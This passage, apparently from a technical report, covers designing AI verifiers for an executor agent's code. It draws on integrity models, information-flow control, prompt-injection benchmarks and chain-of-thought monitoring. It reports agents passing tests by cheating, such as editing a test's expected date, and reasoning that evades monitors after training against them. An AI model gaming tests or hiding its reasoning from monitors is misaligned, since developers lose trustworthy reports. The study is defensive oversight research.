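The program can also start each stage in a new session that receives all the evidence released so far but none of the earlier verdicts. This addresses a weakness in locked verdicts, since people may stick to what they have already said. Otgaar and colleagues cite an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict that affected their final one. A model might do the same, because models rate their own earlier actions too favorably when those actions appear in the same conversation. A developer can test this by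 running the later stages with and without the earlier verdicts.

Separate sessions work only if the verifier's tools can't reach information meant for a later stage. If the verifier can search the executor's working folder during stage 1, it may find the final report, or a note attached to the code change that makes the same argument. The controlling program therefore has to restrict which files the verifier can open as well as what goes into its prompt.

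The schedule also needs four reviews instead of one. In Song's experiments, repeated reviews produced many more false findings, so at each stage the verifier should give a verdict on the same list of requirements rather than look for more faults.

### When a later item reverses a verdict

The schedule is meant to produce some reversals. A verifier that misses the fault in stage 1 and approves the function should change its verdict in stage 2, when the March invoice comes out on the wrong date. The controlling program keeps both verdicts and the test result that caused the change, so the developer can see that the verifier had good reason to change.

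A reversal in stage 4 needs more scrutiny, especially if it turns a confident rejection into an approval. The verifier should have to name a new fact and say where to find it. If the explanation contains only an argument that the March test is out of date, it adds no new fact, and the earlier rejection should stand.

But suppose the explanation cites a new company policy that permanently moves a customer's billing day after a short month. If the policy is real, the function is correct and the verifier was wrong to reject it. Dror and colleagues' rule for confident judgments would then require a blind review, in which a new session receives the policy and the evidence from the first two stages, but not the executor's explanation or any earlier verdict. If that session also approves the change, the approval is based on the policy rather than the executor's argument. If it disagrees with the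 revised verdict, a person should decide, using the full log.

Stage 3 can also reveal that the executor broke a process requirement, such as the ban on opening customers' payment records. The verifier should record that failure separately, without changing its verdict on the dates.

For the blind review, the controlling program should fetch the policy from the company's own records, because the executor might have altered any copy in its working folder.

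## Restricting who may change the evidence

Fetching the billing policy from the company's records protects the verifier only if the executor cannot write to those records. The same applies to the older tests, the trace and the place where the controlling program saves verdicts. Computer scientists call this protection "integrity", and designers of systems that need it still use two models, from 1977 and 1987.

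### Biba's integrity levels

Kenneth Biba described the earlier model in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Military computers already had rules for keeping secrets, but those rules did not stop people from corrupting data. Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, so it cannot be secret. But logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency, so very few people should be able to change it. One security label cannot meet both needs, so Biba gave each item a separate integrity level, based on the damage that unauthorized changes could cause. Programs also have integrity levels, based on how far the organization trusts their users.

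The version usually known as the Biba model is the strict integrity policy. Its two main rules are:

- No reading down: a program may read an item only if level(program) ≤ level(item).
- No writing up: a program may change an item only if level(item) ≤ level(program).

Another rule stops a program from invoking one at a higher level.

In the billing case, suppose that trusted material has level 2, while the executor and its output have level 1. The executor may read the clerk's request and the older tests. It cannot change the expected date in the March test, because that would be writing up. The rule against reading down prevents indirect damage. Without it, a level-2 program could read a corrupted level-1 file and copy the error into a level-2 file. With both rules in force, whenever a program carries information from one item to another:

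level(destination) ≤ level(program) ≤ level(source)

The same holds at every further step, so information from a low-level item never reaches a higher-level one, however many programs handle it.

Biba also described a low-water-mark policy, which lets a program read anything but lowers its level to match the least trusted item it has read:

new level(program) = min(level(program), level(item))

The report itself describes this policy as having "rather disagreeable behavior". Halfway through its work, a program can lose the right to change files it needs, and it can recover only by being restarted. Researchers at Stony Brook University call this self-revocation and note that ordinary applications cannot handle the resulting failures.

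The same report describes two looser policies. The ring policy forbids a program from writing to a higher level but lets it read anything without losing its own level, and makes the program responsible for checking what it reads. An audit policy blocks nothing and only records, for each item, the lowest level of information that could have influenced it.

None of these policies makes a program correct, so a verifier can still misjudge perfectly protected evidence. Biba assumed that somebody had already checked each program, and tried only to stop others from corrupting it afterwards. Purdue University's *Access Control* course slides point out that a program can introduce bad data without reading any, so integrity always requires some trust in the program.

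### Why a verifier cannot follow Biba's rules

A verifier should have level 2, because its verdict decides whether a change reaches customers. But it has to read the new date function, which has level 1.

| Policy | When the verifier reads the function | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | The computer refuses access | The verifier cannot judge the function |
| Low-water mark | The verifier drops to level 1 | It can no longer write to a level-2 verdict record |
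| Ring | The verifier stays at level 2 | The verdict counts as trusted, even if the function's comments swayed it |
| Audit | The system notes exposure to level-1 data | The verdict stands, with a mark showing that the executor could have influenced it |

Starting the verifier at level 1 does not help, because it could then read everything but still not write to the verdict record.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data contained. For example, an agent can forward three emails without reading them. Verification is not data independent, because a correct function and a faulty one require different verdicts, and this makes the problem hard to avoid. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) concludes that tasks which depend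 on untrusted data are impossible under Biba's rule, so a system needs a channel for endorsement. Endorsing data means deliberately raising its integrity label, normally after a check.

An ordinary AI verifier in effect follows the ring policy, since it reads whatever it receives and developers still trust its verdict. Biba accepted that arrangement only if some form of program verification had shown that bad input could not corrupt the program's output, and nobody has shown this for a language model.

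### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

David Clark and David Wilson took a different approach in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Businesses have long controlled fraud and error by limiting how employees can change a record, as well as which employees can change it. A bank clerk cannot simply type a new balance into an account, but can use a program that transfers money and records both sides of the transfer. The model has four main parts:

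| Term | Meaning | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Data that only certified procedures may change | The saved tests and the log of their results |
| Unconstrained data item | Data that has not passed a check | The executor's change and its final report |
| Transformation procedure | A certified program that takes constrained data from one valid state to another | A program that runs the saved tests and logs the results |
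| Integrity verification procedure | A check that constrained data are in a valid state | A comparison of the tests with the copy saved before the work began |

The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data. Every procedure also appends enough information to a log for someone to reconstruct what it did.

The list must follow separation of duty, which means dividing a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. If one employee authorizes an order, another records the delivery and a third authorizes the payment, several people would have to conspire to get a payment made for goods that never arrived. Under the same principle, whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

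Under Clark and Wilson's rule for unconstrained data, a certified procedure may read such data if, for every possible value, it either produces valid constrained data or rejects the input. This can resolve the verifier's difficulty because the procedure can produce a trusted finding about the executor's function, such as "the test expects 31 March, and the function returned 28 March", while the function itself remains untrusted.

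Even running the function requires some care, because Biba's report treats executing a program as a form of reading it. A test program that loads the function and runs it with its own permissions could let the executor's code alter the results. The following procedure keeps the two apart:

1. A program copies the new function into a clean copy of the original project. It leaves out any edits to the older tests.
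2. A separate process runs the function on a fixed set of joining dates. This process has no network access and can write only to a new, empty folder.
3. A checking program reads the output, rejects anything that is not a list of dates, and compares the dates with those in the saved tests.
4. The checking program appends the results to the run log, together with a hash of the function. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone edits the file.

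*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs agents and can separate their duties in much the same way. One agent builds a program but cannot run it. Another runs the program without a network connection, cannot change it, and writes only to a fresh output folder.

A developer can plausibly certify the checking program because it checks only whether its input is a list of dates and whether each date matches. The log entry shows only how the function behaved on the chosen dates. It cannot rule out a fault on other dates, or code that behaves differently when it detects a test.

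### Why a language model is hard to certify

Certifying a language model in the same way would require showing that it gives an acceptable verdict on every possible input. But there is no exact specification of an acceptable verdict on a code change, and any sentence in the input may affect the output.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this problem a failure of "judgment integrity". The paper distinguishes it from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in data and the model obeys it. In a failure of judgment integrity, the model is misled by data it has to read to make a decision, without mistaking the data for a command. One of the paper's examples is an agent that reviews a submitted paper. In the billing case, a comment such as "handles all month lengths" contains no instruction but could still make the verifier less likely to check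 March.

The paper's condition for judgment integrity covers every change to the data that is irrelevant to the task, and closely resembles Thompson's test for irrelevant context in forensic science. Developers can test a model on many such changes, but never on all of them. Current models also fail some of these tests. Khullar and colleagues found that moving a patch elsewhere in the conversation changed how models rated it.

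Recent security designs therefore keep the model outside the trusted part of the system. In *APPA* (2026), the model can propose actions but "cannot manufacture authorization". *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security standard under which application logic or a policy engine, never the model, decides who can access what. These designs limit what a misled model can do, but don't try to guarantee that it won't be misled.

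### How labels spread through a model's context

Information-flow control puts these ideas into practice by attaching labels to data and tracking them as programs combine it. Costa and colleagues built an agent system called FIDES that does this. In its simplest form, every piece of data has one of two integrity labels, trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When data are combined, the result is trusted only if everything that went into it was trusted:

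T + T = T

T + U = U

U + U = U

This is the low-water-mark rule in another notation. The clerk's request is labeled T and the new function is labeled U. If the verifier lists the correct invoice dates from the request alone, the list is labeled T, but if it reads the function first, the list is labeled U, even if every date is right.

In an ordinary program, a developer can often trace exactly which inputs affected a value, but nobody can do this reliably for a language model, because any part of its reply may depend on anything in its context. FIDES therefore gives the reply the combined label of the whole conversation. Once one untrusted comment enters the context, FIDES labels everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, including a sentence that only repeats the clerk's request.

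Costa and colleagues describe a more informative alternative, in which each label is the set of people who could have written the data, and combining two items merges their sets. A verdict based on the request and the function would have the label {clerk, executor}. A developer could see from this label that the executor could have influenced the verdict, but not whether it did.

The main way to stop a label from spreading is to keep untrusted text out of the main conversation. FIDES stores such text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can then call a separate model, which has no tools, to read the text and answer a question about it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) similarly uses a subagent that returns a labeled result. The main agent's level stays the same as long as the agent does not open that result.

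Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, developed a programming language in which every value and conversation has a label. A program can copy a conversation, clear the copy and use it to read untrusted material, which makes the idea of a fresh session precise. They also used computer-checked proofs to show that the language tracks labels correctly. But tracking protects only the data it covers, and in an earlier system they found that error messages from a failed attempt could influence the next attempt without carrying a label. A verifier would have the same gap if its developer copied the executor's error messages into a new session and treated them as trusted.

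*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), a design, not yet built, for protecting agents' memory, treats the model itself as an input with the lowest authority. Anything the model writes therefore has the lowest authority too, and only the owner can raise it. Under this rule, a language model's verdict is always just evidence, even if the model has read only trusted material.

### What the agent experiments found

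Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as handling email or bank payments while attackers hide instructions in the data. With its rules on, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. On the banking tasks, Garby and colleagues' agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Using GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the tasks without attacks, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL, the earlier system, with its own rules on.

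However, strict rules can also stop an agent from completing its tasks. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes a monitor that controls everything an agent sends out of its isolated environment. A written policy settles the clear cases, and the monitor holds the rest until another language model decides whether to allow them. On AgentDojo, the monitor cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks. When the monitor refused every unclear case instead, the agent completed only 42.7%, and any further drop in successful attacks was within the normal variation between runs.

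Hempel and colleagues trust the deciding model "to be benign, but not to be correct", because it reads untrusted content and an attacker could persuade it. They therefore let it decide only the cases that the policy leaves open, so it can never overrule the policy. The same limit would suit a verifier.

*Language-Based Agent Control* reports that all the models it tested resisted all 105 of its AgentDojo attacks even with no rules in force, so for some models the benchmark can no longer show much benefit from adding rules. The attacks are also hidden instructions, which differ from an executor's sincere but mistaken argument. The experiments are good evidence that a system can limit a misled model's actions, but little evidence about whether the model's judgments will be right.

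### Endorsing a verdict

If untrusted text can influence everything the verifier writes, the system still needs a way to turn that output into a decision it can use. One approach is to allow only a few possible answers. FIDES can restrict the reading model to yes or no, so the untrusted text can pass on at most one bit. Eisenach and colleagues describe a reader that can return only "yes", "no" or "unclear", which limits the influence of each reading to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit step in the program, so an auditor can find every place where untrusted data become trusted.

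Restricting an agent's answer to yes or no works well when the agent sorts email, because an attacker cannot fit a bank account number into that answer. It is much less helpful for a verifier, because an executor that submits a faulty function needs only a one-bit answer, "accept". The restriction stops a misled verifier from doing other damage but does not protect the verdict. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own example, where "a wrong *no* is still wrong".

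The safer course is to endorse the facts that a certified procedure can check, and to give the model's verdict less power:

release = saved tests pass AND verifier accepts AND developer approves

Under this rule, the verifier can block a change that passes the tests, but it cannot approve one that fails them. The failed March test would stop the faulty billing function even if the executor's explanation had convinced the verifier. The rule will wrongly block some changes, for example when a test is out of date, and a developer then has to correct the test before the change can be released.

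If no saved test covers the fault, the rule depends on the verifier and the developer. A second source of approval may help. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) raises the trust level of stored information only when at least two independent parties support it. The parties must use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains, which stops one party from posing as two. But parties that are independent in this sense can still make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers and still shared many errors.

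### Permissions for the billing change

Eisenach and colleagues define separation of duty for agents as the rule that no party able to author an effect may also authorize it. Combining this rule with Biba's rule against writing up and Clark and Wilson's certified procedures gives the following permissions for the billing case. "Everyone" means the people and programs working on the change.

| Item | Read | Write | Append | Approve |
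|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement (request and billing rules) | Everyone | Clerk for the request, billing staff for the rules | Nobody | Billing manager |
| Code | Everyone | Executor, in a working copy | Nobody | Developer |
| Tests | Everyone | Developers | Executor, as proposals only | A developer who did not write the test |
| Run log | Verifier and developer, then executor after the verdict | Nobody | Checking program | Nobody |
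| Trace | Everyone | Nobody | Logging software | Nobody |
| Verdict | Executor and developer | Nobody | Controlling program, from the verifier's answer | Developer, for release |

Most of the reading permissions follow from Biba's model, which lets a low-level program read high-level material. The executor needs to read the request to do its job, and doing so cannot damage the request. But Biba's rules do not prevent cheating that requires only read access, as when the executor copied the expected answers into its financial reports. In the table, the executor therefore cannot read the run log until after the verdict, in case the log reveals checks it has not seen. A new verifier session cannot read earlier verdicts, so that it can reach its own conclusion.

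**Requirement.** The rule against writing up stops the executor from changing the requirement to fit its function. The billing manager's approval provides separation of duty, because a clerk who wants one customer's invoice corrected should not be able to change the company's rules alone.

**Code.** The executor's working copy has level 1, so the executor may change it. The code that customers use has level 2, and only a developer can move a change into it. The developer's approval should apply to one exact version. In L3M, for instance, a human approves the file that controls how a program is built, and the system stores the file's hash. Any later edit changes the hash and cancels the approval.

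The executor may suggest the February test, which is useful, but it may also suggest a new expected date for March. Until a developer approves them, both suggestions are unconstrained data, and the checking program ignores them and runs all the older tests. Running every older test also prevents the executor from getting a clean result by running only the tests that pass, which write protection alone would not stop.

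**Run log and trace.** Only the checking program and the logging software can add entries, and nobody can change existing ones, as Clark and Wilson's logging rule implies. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) also calls for protecting logs of an agent's past actions from unauthorized changes. Signing or chaining the entries would make tampering easier to detect. A protected trace reliably records what the executor wrote, which may still be false.

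The verifier returns its verdict to the controlling program instead of writing to the record directly. The program checks the verdict's format, adds the hash of the code and a list of everyone who could have influenced the verdict, and appends the entry to the record. If the verifier later revises a verdict, the original stays in the record, and the developer who approves the release can see both.

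The permission list needs protection too. Under Clark and Wilson's model, only the person who certifies a procedure may change the list of who can use it, and that person may not run the procedure. An executor with administrator rights on the company's server could ignore the list entirely. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that their system enforces the permissions a human chooses but cannot ensure that those choices are sensible.

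### Why the verifier should not repair the work

The table gives the verifier no write access to the code, even though a verifier that finds the wrong March date could often correct the function itself and save a round of work. If it rewrote the function and then accepted it, the same agent would have produced and authorized the change. It would also be judging its work in the same conversation in which it did that work, the condition under which Khullar and colleagues found models most lenient. The earlier test results would no longer apply, because they belong to a version with a different hash.

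Write access also gives a mistaken or misled verifier more ways to do harm. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude's programs than it repaired, whereas a verifier that could only accept or reject the programs could not have broken any.

In the same experiment, GPT-5.5's programs worked much more often after Claude had corrected them, so a complete ban on repairs would lose that improvement. A developer can keep it by treating the repairing model as a new executor. The verifier records its rejection and its reasons, another session writes the repair, and the checking program runs every saved test again. A verifier that had no part in the repair then judges the new version.

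## Does the executor's reasoning help the verifier or mislead it?

Even if permissions stop the executor from changing the March test, it can still write a persuasive explanation, and the developer has to decide whether the verifier should read it. In the billing case, the executor's reasoning might include the sentence "The March test still expects the 31st, so I'll change it to the 28th", which would direct a verifier to the fault. Or it might contain only the incomplete diagnosis about short months, and a verifier that trusted it would check only February.

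The executor's reasoning can reveal a mistake or an intention that the finished work hides, but a fluent argument can also make wrong work look right. Recent experiments support both claims, and the effect depends heavily on how capable the verifier is compared with the executor.

### Judging the same answers with and without reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares how judge models assess the same answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. The judges saw the question and the final answer in both conditions. The main experiment used ten judges and 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which ask for facts, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

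Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered questions from Natural Questions and got only 23.2% right. When the same model judged the answers, seeing the reasoning cut its agreement with the truth from 58.2% to 33.2%, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement from 75.8% to 84.0%.

Agreement mixes false acceptances with false rejections. Tu and colleagues define the first as a share of the wrong answers and the second as a share of the correct ones, but the figures they print are shares of all answers. Dividing by the right totals gives the error rates. With the reasoning in view, for example, Qwen3-8B's false acceptances made up 65.8% of all answers, and 76.8% of all answers were wrong:

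false acceptance rate = 65.8 / 76.8 = 86%

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without reasoning | With reasoning | Correct answers rejected, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

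All seven judges that the researchers classed as weak accepted more wrong answers after seeing the reasoning. The three strong ones accepted fewer, but also rejected more correct answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score improved only because wrong answers were so common. At these error rates, if it judged the 100 changes in the earlier hypothetical example, 20 of which are wrong, it would make about 13 mistakes without the reasoning and about 37 with it. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the reasoning helps this judge only when more than about 62% of the work is wrong.

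On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were correct, the overall score is misleading in the other direction. Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but only because it accepted almost every answer, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12. Tu and colleagues also assembled a set of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to harder mathematics problems. On that set, Qwen3-8B's agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9%, and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%.

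The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so some of the false rejections may only mean that the judge was unsure. They also had to reply without reasoning first, and may have relied on the executor's reasoning because they had none of their own. A verifier that could run the billing program for a year of dates would have other evidence to compare with the explanation.

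### When the executor is as capable as the verifier

Tu and colleagues repeated the test with answers from stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage from seeing the reasoning disappeared as those models improved.

| Author of the answers | Correct answers | Sonnet 4.5's agreement without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
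| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 73.0% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 90.0% | 55.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning made all six judges in that test accept more answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o's from 17% to 87%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1 writes plausible, well-organized reasoning even when its answer is wrong, but did not test this. The rows may not be strictly comparable, because Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions varies from 23.2% to 44.8% across the study's experiments, which suggests that the questions changed. But within each row, the judge saw the same answers with and without the reasoning.

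The clearest gain came when a strong judge read the reasoning of a much weaker model, but many verifiers in use are not much stronger than the model they review. OpenAI's code reviewer, for instance, uses the same underlying model that writes much of the code.

Mathematics was a partial exception. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to GSM8K, seeing the reasoning cut its false rejections from 43% to 12%, though it also accepted 6 of the 22 wrong answers instead of 3. The reasoning probably helped because a judge can check a worked solution line by line, whereas reasoning about a fact often amounts to "I remember that it was 1958", which leaves nothing to check.

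A fresh session does not help much if the developer pastes the old reasoning into it. In another test on Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged them immediately after writing them, and 61.7% when it judged them in a separate prompt that included the reasoning. When the separate prompt left out the reasoning, it accepted 53.7%.

### What judges respond to in the reasoning

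Tu and colleagues next altered the reasoning but left the answers unchanged. To make the reasoning less fluent, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. To make it less factual, they falsified some of these statements, for example by changing 365 days to 100. Qwen3-8B had written the answers, and 44.8% were correct. The table shows the share of answers that three of the judges accepted.

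| Judge | No reasoning | Original reasoning | True statements at the end | True statements at the start | One false statement, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 86.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 39.2% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

For Qwen3-8B, adding four irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning eliminated the increase in acceptance it had produced. This supports the idea that much of its persuasive effect came from smooth prose. False statements usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more of them had no consistent effect.

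The stronger judges were stricter than Qwen3-8B but not much better at telling which flaws mattered. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1% of the answers when 44.8% were correct, so it rejected nearly every correct answer because of irrelevant sentences in the reasoning. The inserted text also made the reasoning longer and stranger, which a judge might have taken as a sign that the executor had malfunctioned.

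### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

A flaw in the reasoning is weak evidence against an answer if correct answers often come with flawed reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines 237 solutions that three leading models wrote for 79 hard physics questions. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled their disagreements. Of the 154 solutions that reached the correct answer, 24 contained an error.

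Only two of those 24 errors undermined the argument for the answer. The others were in side remarks, in attempts the model later abandoned or repaired, or in calculations where the slip did not affect the result. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found a similar pattern in synthetic school mathematics, where the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5% to 31.6% as problems became longer. A verifier that rejects an answer whenever it finds a mistake in the reasoning will therefore reject many correct ones. This may account for some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections.

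Recent models can nevertheless get useful information from reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in the solutions without knowing the correct answers. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions it flagged and the share of sound solutions it passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.84 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.80, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.53. Fable 5 flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 4% of the sound ones.

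But those strong readers were easy to mislead about whether the final answer was right. In another test, the researchers took solutions with wrong answers and told the models that the answers were "known correct". Fable 5 then flagged 19% of the faulty solutions, down from 83%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 27%, down from 84%. Seven models had previously identified the exact step where the first error occurred in a total of 177 cases. After the false assurance, they passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

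The assurance came from the researchers' instructions, so the same claim from an executor might have less influence. Still, the result suggests treating the steps of an argument differently from claims that its conclusion is correct. In the billing case, the executor's account of how it calculates the next invoice date gives the verifier something to test. "Fixed. All tests pass." is only a claim of success, and the checking program can supply the test results itself.

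### Reasoning that reveals cheating

The best evidence for showing a verifier the executor's reasoning concerns verifiers that look for misconduct. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026) collected 3,632 runs in which agents passed a task's tests without solving the task as intended. GPT-5.4 then scored each run for suspiciousness. The table shows how many of these runs it would catch at a threshold that flags 5% of honest runs.

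| What GPT-5.4 saw of the cheating runs | Runs caught |
|---|---|
| Actions, tool output and full reasoning | 82% |
| The same, with explicit mentions of cheating edited out of the reasoning | 62% |
| Actions and tool output only | 44% |

The researchers had told the agents to look for ways to beat the tests, which probably made the reasoning unusually frank. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) points out that such instructions tend to show up in a model's reasoning, and that reading the reasoning is less reliable when the influence is implicit. Honest runs also have the same average score in all three conditions, which suggests that they kept their reasoning in all three. A verifier that never saw reasoning from any run would compare only actions, and its detection rate could be higher or lower than 44%.

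However, other studies also suggest that the executor's reasoning helps the verifier. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small models that run their input through the same layers several times. A reader who saw only the models' actions did much worse than one who saw their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models misleading hints and checked whether they acknowledged the hints' influence. A verifier that read only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

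Reasoning can also help a verifier recognize real success. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), judges reviewed agents' work on websites from their actions, screenshots and reasoning. Removing the original reasoning lowered the share of successful runs that the judges accepted by up to about 13 percentage points. This is probably because clicks are hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do. The study also found that altered reasoning could greatly increase false acceptances, even when the actions and screenshots stayed the same.

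Reasoning may become less useful if developers train models against whatever reads it. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which found that such training produces reasoning that evades the reader. Training on a flawed reward can do similar damage. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that two models' reasoning sometimes collapsed to phrases such as "Output code" while their outputs kept exploiting the reward. Using a much stronger reader raised the two detection scores by an average of only 0.09 and 0.12, because the reasoning no longer contained the information the reader needed. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a method for training models to produce more informative reasoning, so the loss may not be permanent.

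If a verifier's verdicts are used as training rewards, developers who want the executor's reasoning to stay informative should hide it from that verifier and use it only in separate checks for misconduct.

### Verifiers seldom mention what swayed them

A developer might show the verifier everything, ask it to explain its verdict and look for signs of bias in the explanation. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues tested whether this would work in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026). Six judge models chose the better of two answers to a factual question, or the better of two stories, and gave a short reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, then swapped the labels.

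Swapping labels that attributed one story to a human and the other to a language model changed how often a judge chose the first story by 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the judge. No judge mentioned the source in more than 2% of its explanations. Labels that dated factual answers to 1950 or 2025 shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points, and none of its explanations mentioned the dates. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), which reports an earlier experiment with two judges, found no explanation that referred to a label.

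Some judges did mention certain labels, but these mentions were no better a guide to bias. Gemma-3-27B referred to the dates in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, and its choices still shifted by 37 points. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, yet swapping that label shifted its choices by only 3 points. A judge's explanation can therefore omit something that swayed it or mention something that barely affected it. The models are old by current standards, and each judge had to give its choice before its reason, so the explanation could only defend a choice it had already made.

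Newer models can also be misled. In another test by Yeadon and colleagues, models read 50 sound physics solutions after being told that a different, wrong answer was "known correct". They newly flagged a solution in 199 cases, and in 165 of these they blamed a particular step in the argument. A developer who read only the explanation would see what looked like a specific technical objection, with no hint that the supplied answer had prompted it.

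Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the billing case in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They asked eight models whether pieces of code contained security flaws, and changed only the information accompanying the code. When the prompt said that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE" rather than "SAFE", Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 28 percentage points more of the real flaws, but it also flagged 32 points more of the sound code. GPT 5.2 instead detected 9 points fewer of the real flaws. The earlier verdict changed how readily the models flagged code but did not make them better at telling flawed code from sound code. A lower threshold has a similar effect in Thompson's model of fingerprint examiners.

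The researchers also attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Five open models had detection rates 13 to 24 points higher when the code was attributed to the junior developer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall detection rate barely changed, but it missed 12 flaws only when the code was attributed to the engineer and 15 others only when it was attributed to the junior developer. Anyone testing a verifier for this kind of bias should therefore compare its verdicts on each piece of work, as well as its average score.

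### When to show the reasoning

When the verifier must judge whether the work is correct, withholding the reasoning is the better default if the verifier is no more capable than the executor, or if the answer depends on facts the verifier cannot look up. Reasoning did the most damage under those conditions in Tu and colleagues' experiments. An explanation also helps less when the verifier can run the work or consult independent sources. For example, checking the billing function against a year of invoice dates shows whether it is correct more reliably than the executor's diagnosis could.

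Showing the verifier the executor's reasoning is more useful when the reasoning is part of what the user asked for, as with a mathematical proof, or when the work is a long derivation that the verifier could not easily reproduce. In these cases, the verifier should be a strong model with room to reason before it answers. It should be told to check whether each error affects the result, since a mistake in an abandoned attempt is not a reason to reject the work.

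The executor's intentions are relevant to a search for misconduct, so the developer can give that search to a second verifier that reads the reasoning alongside the trace. This verifier does not decide whether the invoice dates are right. If it finds the sentence about changing the March test, it reports the matching entry in the trace, and the developer can confirm the edit there without relying on anyone's account of it. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the executor followed the rules, because an executor can break a rule without writing about it.

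No published error rate can settle whether a particular verifier should see a particular executor's reasoning, so a developer should compare the verifier's verdicts with and without the reasoning on past changes whose faults are known. The sample should contain about the same proportion of wrong changes as the executor normally produces, and the developer should count false acceptances and false rejections separately. Otherwise, a verifier that has only become stricter or more lenient could look more accurate.

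## Can bias be removed after it has shaped the evidence?

Hiding the executor's reasoning from the verifier works only if that reasoning has not influenced the evidence the verifier receives. In many systems, one agent gathers the evidence and another judges it. Suppose an investigating agent in the billing case reads the executor's diagnosis about short months, runs only the February tests and passes the results to a verifier in a fresh session. The verifier has not seen the diagnosis, but the evidence it receives includes no March results.

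### How bias passes between examiners

In what Dror calls a bias cascade, one bias spreads through several stages of an investigation. For example, police may wrongly tell a crime scene investigator that a death was a homicide, and the investigator may then fail to collect evidence of suicide. If the pathologist hears the same story before the autopsy, it can affect the medical findings too. In a bias snowball, each person who has been swayed adds a new influence. A DNA analyst who knows that an eyewitness identified the suspect may lean toward a match, and a fingerprint examiner may then hear about both the eyewitness and the DNA result.

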